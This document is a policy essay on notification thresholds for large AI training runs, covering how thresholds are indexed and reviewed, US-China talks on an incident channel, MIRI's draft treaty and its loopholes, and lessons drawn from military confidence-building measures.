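Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models pose little risk and the growing number of small developers who can afford to cross it are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

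Indexing changes the threshold automatically by a formula, and different formulas give very different thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If legislators had raised the European threshold at that rate from 2024, it would have reached 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, too high to cover most of that year's Claude models. If they had instead lowered it threefold a year to account for better algorithms, it would have fallen to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run costing between $1 million and $2.5 million would have required a notice.

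Developers can also anticipate an indexed change. If the threshold is due to fall from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 January, a company planning a run of 8 × 10^24 can avoid notification by starting in December. The law could prevent this by applying the new threshold to runs still under way and giving developers a few weeks to send the notice. An index also needs data that developers control. McCandlish said that outsiders had often overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models, so an efficiency index based on their estimates would have left the threshold too high.

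A scheduled review gives officials a fixed date to reconsider the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions of frontier models and developers, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. The report goes to the legislature, which would have to pass any change. A developer could delay a change by a year or more by publishing revealing figures just after the report is due. Anthropic instead disclosed its figures four weeks before the deadline.

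Under continuous assessment, an authority can act whenever the evidence changes. The Commission comes close to this because it can adjust the threshold through secondary legislation and designate individual models below it. Developers have no fixed date to plan around, but they can still delay the evidence by withholding compute figures and test results until a run is finished. They also find it harder to know which rule will apply to a planned run.

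Erben and colleagues recommend both regular reviews and ongoing assessment by regulators and experts. Scheduled reviews force officials to make a decision, and ongoing assessment lets them respond to a sudden advance. Both would work better if large developers had to report the training compute and main test results of every new model to the authority each quarter, in confidence, including models below the threshold. Companies could then delay publishing these details without delaying revisions to the threshold.

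## Could governments notify each other of training runs?

As of December 2026, no government has publicly agreed to notify another of AI training runs. If the hypothetical developer reports its run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the European Commission, nobody has to tell the US or Chinese government. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither commitment covers training. The most detailed proposal that covers training is MIRI's draft treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI.

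### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China discussed an alert system shortly before President Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Sedensky (2026) describes it in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The passages it quotes do not mention training runs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

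The politics are unsettled. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the talks went ahead while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The U.S. and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

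Governments would use an incident channel only after something had gone wrong, so they wouldn't use it to discuss a training run that ended without an accident, however large. But the same officials could later use the channel to exchange training notices. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

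### The draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. For post-training, the ban would begin at 10^23 FLOP. The hypothetical run is 12 times the general limit. Its 10,000 chips would pass the reporting threshold after 42 minutes and reach the general limit within three days.

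Reports would go to a new Coalition Technical Body, overseen by an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. An earlier version, on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, has an International Superintelligence Agency instead. That agency would have a conference of all member states, an executive council and a technical secretariat (Article III), and it could approve a run by not replying (Article IV).

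| Proposal | Who receives the notice | What it contains | Can the run start without an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book version, *Article IV* | The agency, which keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | Training code and a FLOP estimate, with supervised access to data | Yes, after 30 days, unless the agency extends the review |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The technical body, which informs the United States and China | Training code, training data and a FLOP estimate | No, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
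| Exchange of notices, an earlier step towards that draft | The other government | Not specified | No approval mentioned |

Only the exchange of notices resembles the Vienna Document. Scher and colleagues present it as part of a hypothetical path to the treaty, not as a recommendation. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of major runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after that. The incident channel announced in September could become part of the second step.

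The draft closes some routes to evasion. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling reinforcement learning something else. Because chips can calculate with shorter or longer numbers, the draft counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total. It bars states from breaking up large clusters or rotating chips among small sites to avoid monitoring. It also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's purpose.

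But the draft's definitions don't add separate runs together. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, stop, and continue with another 9 × 10^21 without reporting either run. The commentary refers to the total operations used to train an AI, so Scher and colleagues probably meant to count both. A treaty would have to make this explicit. Generating synthetic data doesn't optimise parameters, so it wouldn't count under the draft's definitions, although the European Commission counts it when the data is private.

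The inspection rules may also have a weakness. The Executive Council would approve short-notice inspections by consensus. Read literally, this rule would allow the United States or China to veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Vienna Document, a host could not refuse an inspection within its quota. The draft partly makes up for the possible veto by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering.

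*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other proposals that would move the largest runs into a shared international laboratory, one above 10^23 FLOP and the other above 10^24. Governments could set a much higher threshold for notifying each other, because they wouldn't have to agree on which runs are too dangerous to allow.

### Earlier ideas from arms control

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures, the steps governments take to reduce uncertainty about one another's intentions. The workshop proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list the measures participants identified, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels showing where content came from, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests.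 The list doesn't include advance notice of training runs, though the proceedings mention observers at military exercises as a precedent. Three years later, the United States and China took up the hotline idea.

The workshop's participants saw two obstacles that also apply to training notices. Private companies develop most of the models, so governments can't simply agree among themselves on what to disclose. And states are reluctant to reveal too much about their capabilities.

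*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) comes closer to the comparison with military exercises, but it concerns AI in tanks, aircraft and other equipment, not the training of general-purpose models. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, proposes that states voluntarily share their plans and budgets for military AI, explain accidents and demonstrate new equipment. Miotto expects states to resist software inspections, which could reveal weaknesses to an adversary. But if a drone appears near a border, the neighbouring state may care more about why it is there than how well its software works.

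This argument supports a short training notice giving the developer, approximate size and start date, but is much harder to reconcile with MIRI's demand for all the code and data. Miotto also cites research on cyber agreements showing that friendly states are open to announcing and observing cyber exercises, while rivals are more likely to exchange only general information about doctrine and organisation. Training notices might therefore begin among allies, who can agree on them most easily but need them least.

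### How a training run differs from a military exercise

Satellite images can show tanks leaving their barracks, but not what the chips in a data centre are doing. This makes it easier to relabel a training run than a military exercise. It also makes splitting harder to detect. Two brigades training side by side look suspicious even if they have separate commanders, but nothing visible from above shows that two data centres are working on the same model. A government also can't tell whether a notice was late if it can't see when the run started.

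A government orders its own military exercises, but it learns of a company's training run only if someone reports it. The United States hasn't required companies to report training runs to the federal government since 2025, so it couldn't reliably notify China even if it wanted to. Companies can also split a run across borders. If the hypothetical developer performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP in each of two countries, and each government counts only the computation on its own territory, neither sends a notice. An agreement should make the developer's home government responsible for counting and reporting all the computation used to train the model, wherever the chips are.

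A government could also move a run from a company to a military laboratory and say that the agreement covers only commercial work. The Soviet Union tried something similar when it transferred army divisions to coastal defence. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may be unwilling to let others track AI chips in sensitive military data centres. An agreement that exempted those sites would leave out the runs that rivals worry about most.

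Unlike a military exercise, a training run leaves behind a model that people can copy. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, so nobody can currently prove to another state that every copy is gone. Late notice is therefore more damaging for a training run than for an exercise. The model's use is also hard to control, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

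Governments have one advantage over the Vienna system, because national law can compel companies to report training runs and fine them for splitting runs, while the Vienna Document could not compel or fine states. Governments could use their own laws to collect the figures and then exchange them. The United States did something comparable in 1998, when it passed a law to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But fining companies would not deter a government from receiving an accurate figure and sending a false one abroad.

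### Does notice help when governments distrust each other?

Miotto argues for confidence-building measures partly because they make inconsistencies easier to detect. Suppose a government declares large training runs at nine data centres, while satellite images and chip sales suggest that it has 12 of similar size. The other three may be serving customers, but a rival government could use a permanent channel to ask about them specifically. Later evidence could contradict a false answer, and an evasive answer would be a warning, as Russia's was before it invaded Ukraine.

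The opposing argument is that notices could make governments feel safer than they are. Imagine that a government sees a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project. The rival declares several runs and says there are no others. An honest government would say this, and so would a dishonest one, so the chance is still 20%. Now suppose the first government searches for the project with methods that would find it 40% of the time, and finds nothing. The chance falls to:

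(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

If the search would find a secret project 90% of the time and it finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 2%. The reassurance comes from the search, and the notice helps mainly by showing where to look.

Notices can also reveal secrets. A report that a company is about to train a much larger model could push a rival to speed up. A list of data centres would help anyone planning sabotage. States would have particular reason for caution under MIRI's draft, which permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. Romansky (2025) adds in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that some states don't want to accept rules their rivals might ignore.

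These objections apply more strongly to MIRI's full reports than to a short notice. Governments could report a range of training compute, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the month training starts, without revealing the model's design or the exact site. Rivals would learn little that helps them build a better model. Exchanging these notices would be worthwhile if governments treated each one as a claim to check. The notices would be a poor basis for agreeing to stop training, because a state that stopped would need much stronger evidence that its rival had stopped too.

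### Are governments running out of time?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments may later want to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can. Chips are spreading to more owners, some through smuggling, while distributed training and more efficient algorithms make small sites more useful. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, require companies to report capabilities, and exchange information with other countries about data centres and AI progress.

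How quickly this option disappears depends heavily on algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, an equivalent model in two years would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the faster rate. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. On its assumptions about chip speed, such a cluster would need more than two years to train the equivalent model at the slower rate of progress, but two days at the faster rate.

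This range is a good reason to doubt any precise deadline. Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return and recommends acting early because of that uncertainty. But the same uncertainty means that governments could accept burdensome restrictions years before they need them, or after the restrictions have stopped being useful. Some of the trends are reversible. Barnett considers states' refusal to accept international verification to be one of these, and new chips could include mechanisms that report their location.

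Another objection is that preserving the option to stop AI has drawbacks even if governments never use it. Barnett would let small buyers purchase fewer chips directly and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track, but universities and small firms would depend more on a few suppliers, some of which compete with them. People who don't expect a halt to be necessary will see less reason to accept these drawbacks.

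Exchanging training notices avoids most of those drawbacks because it doesn't restrict who can buy chips or train models. But it would preserve less of the option, because chips could still spread. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments willing to accept lower assurance. For them, notices of the largest runs could still give early warning of frontier models, even after models with older capabilities had become cheap enough to train on unmonitored chips.
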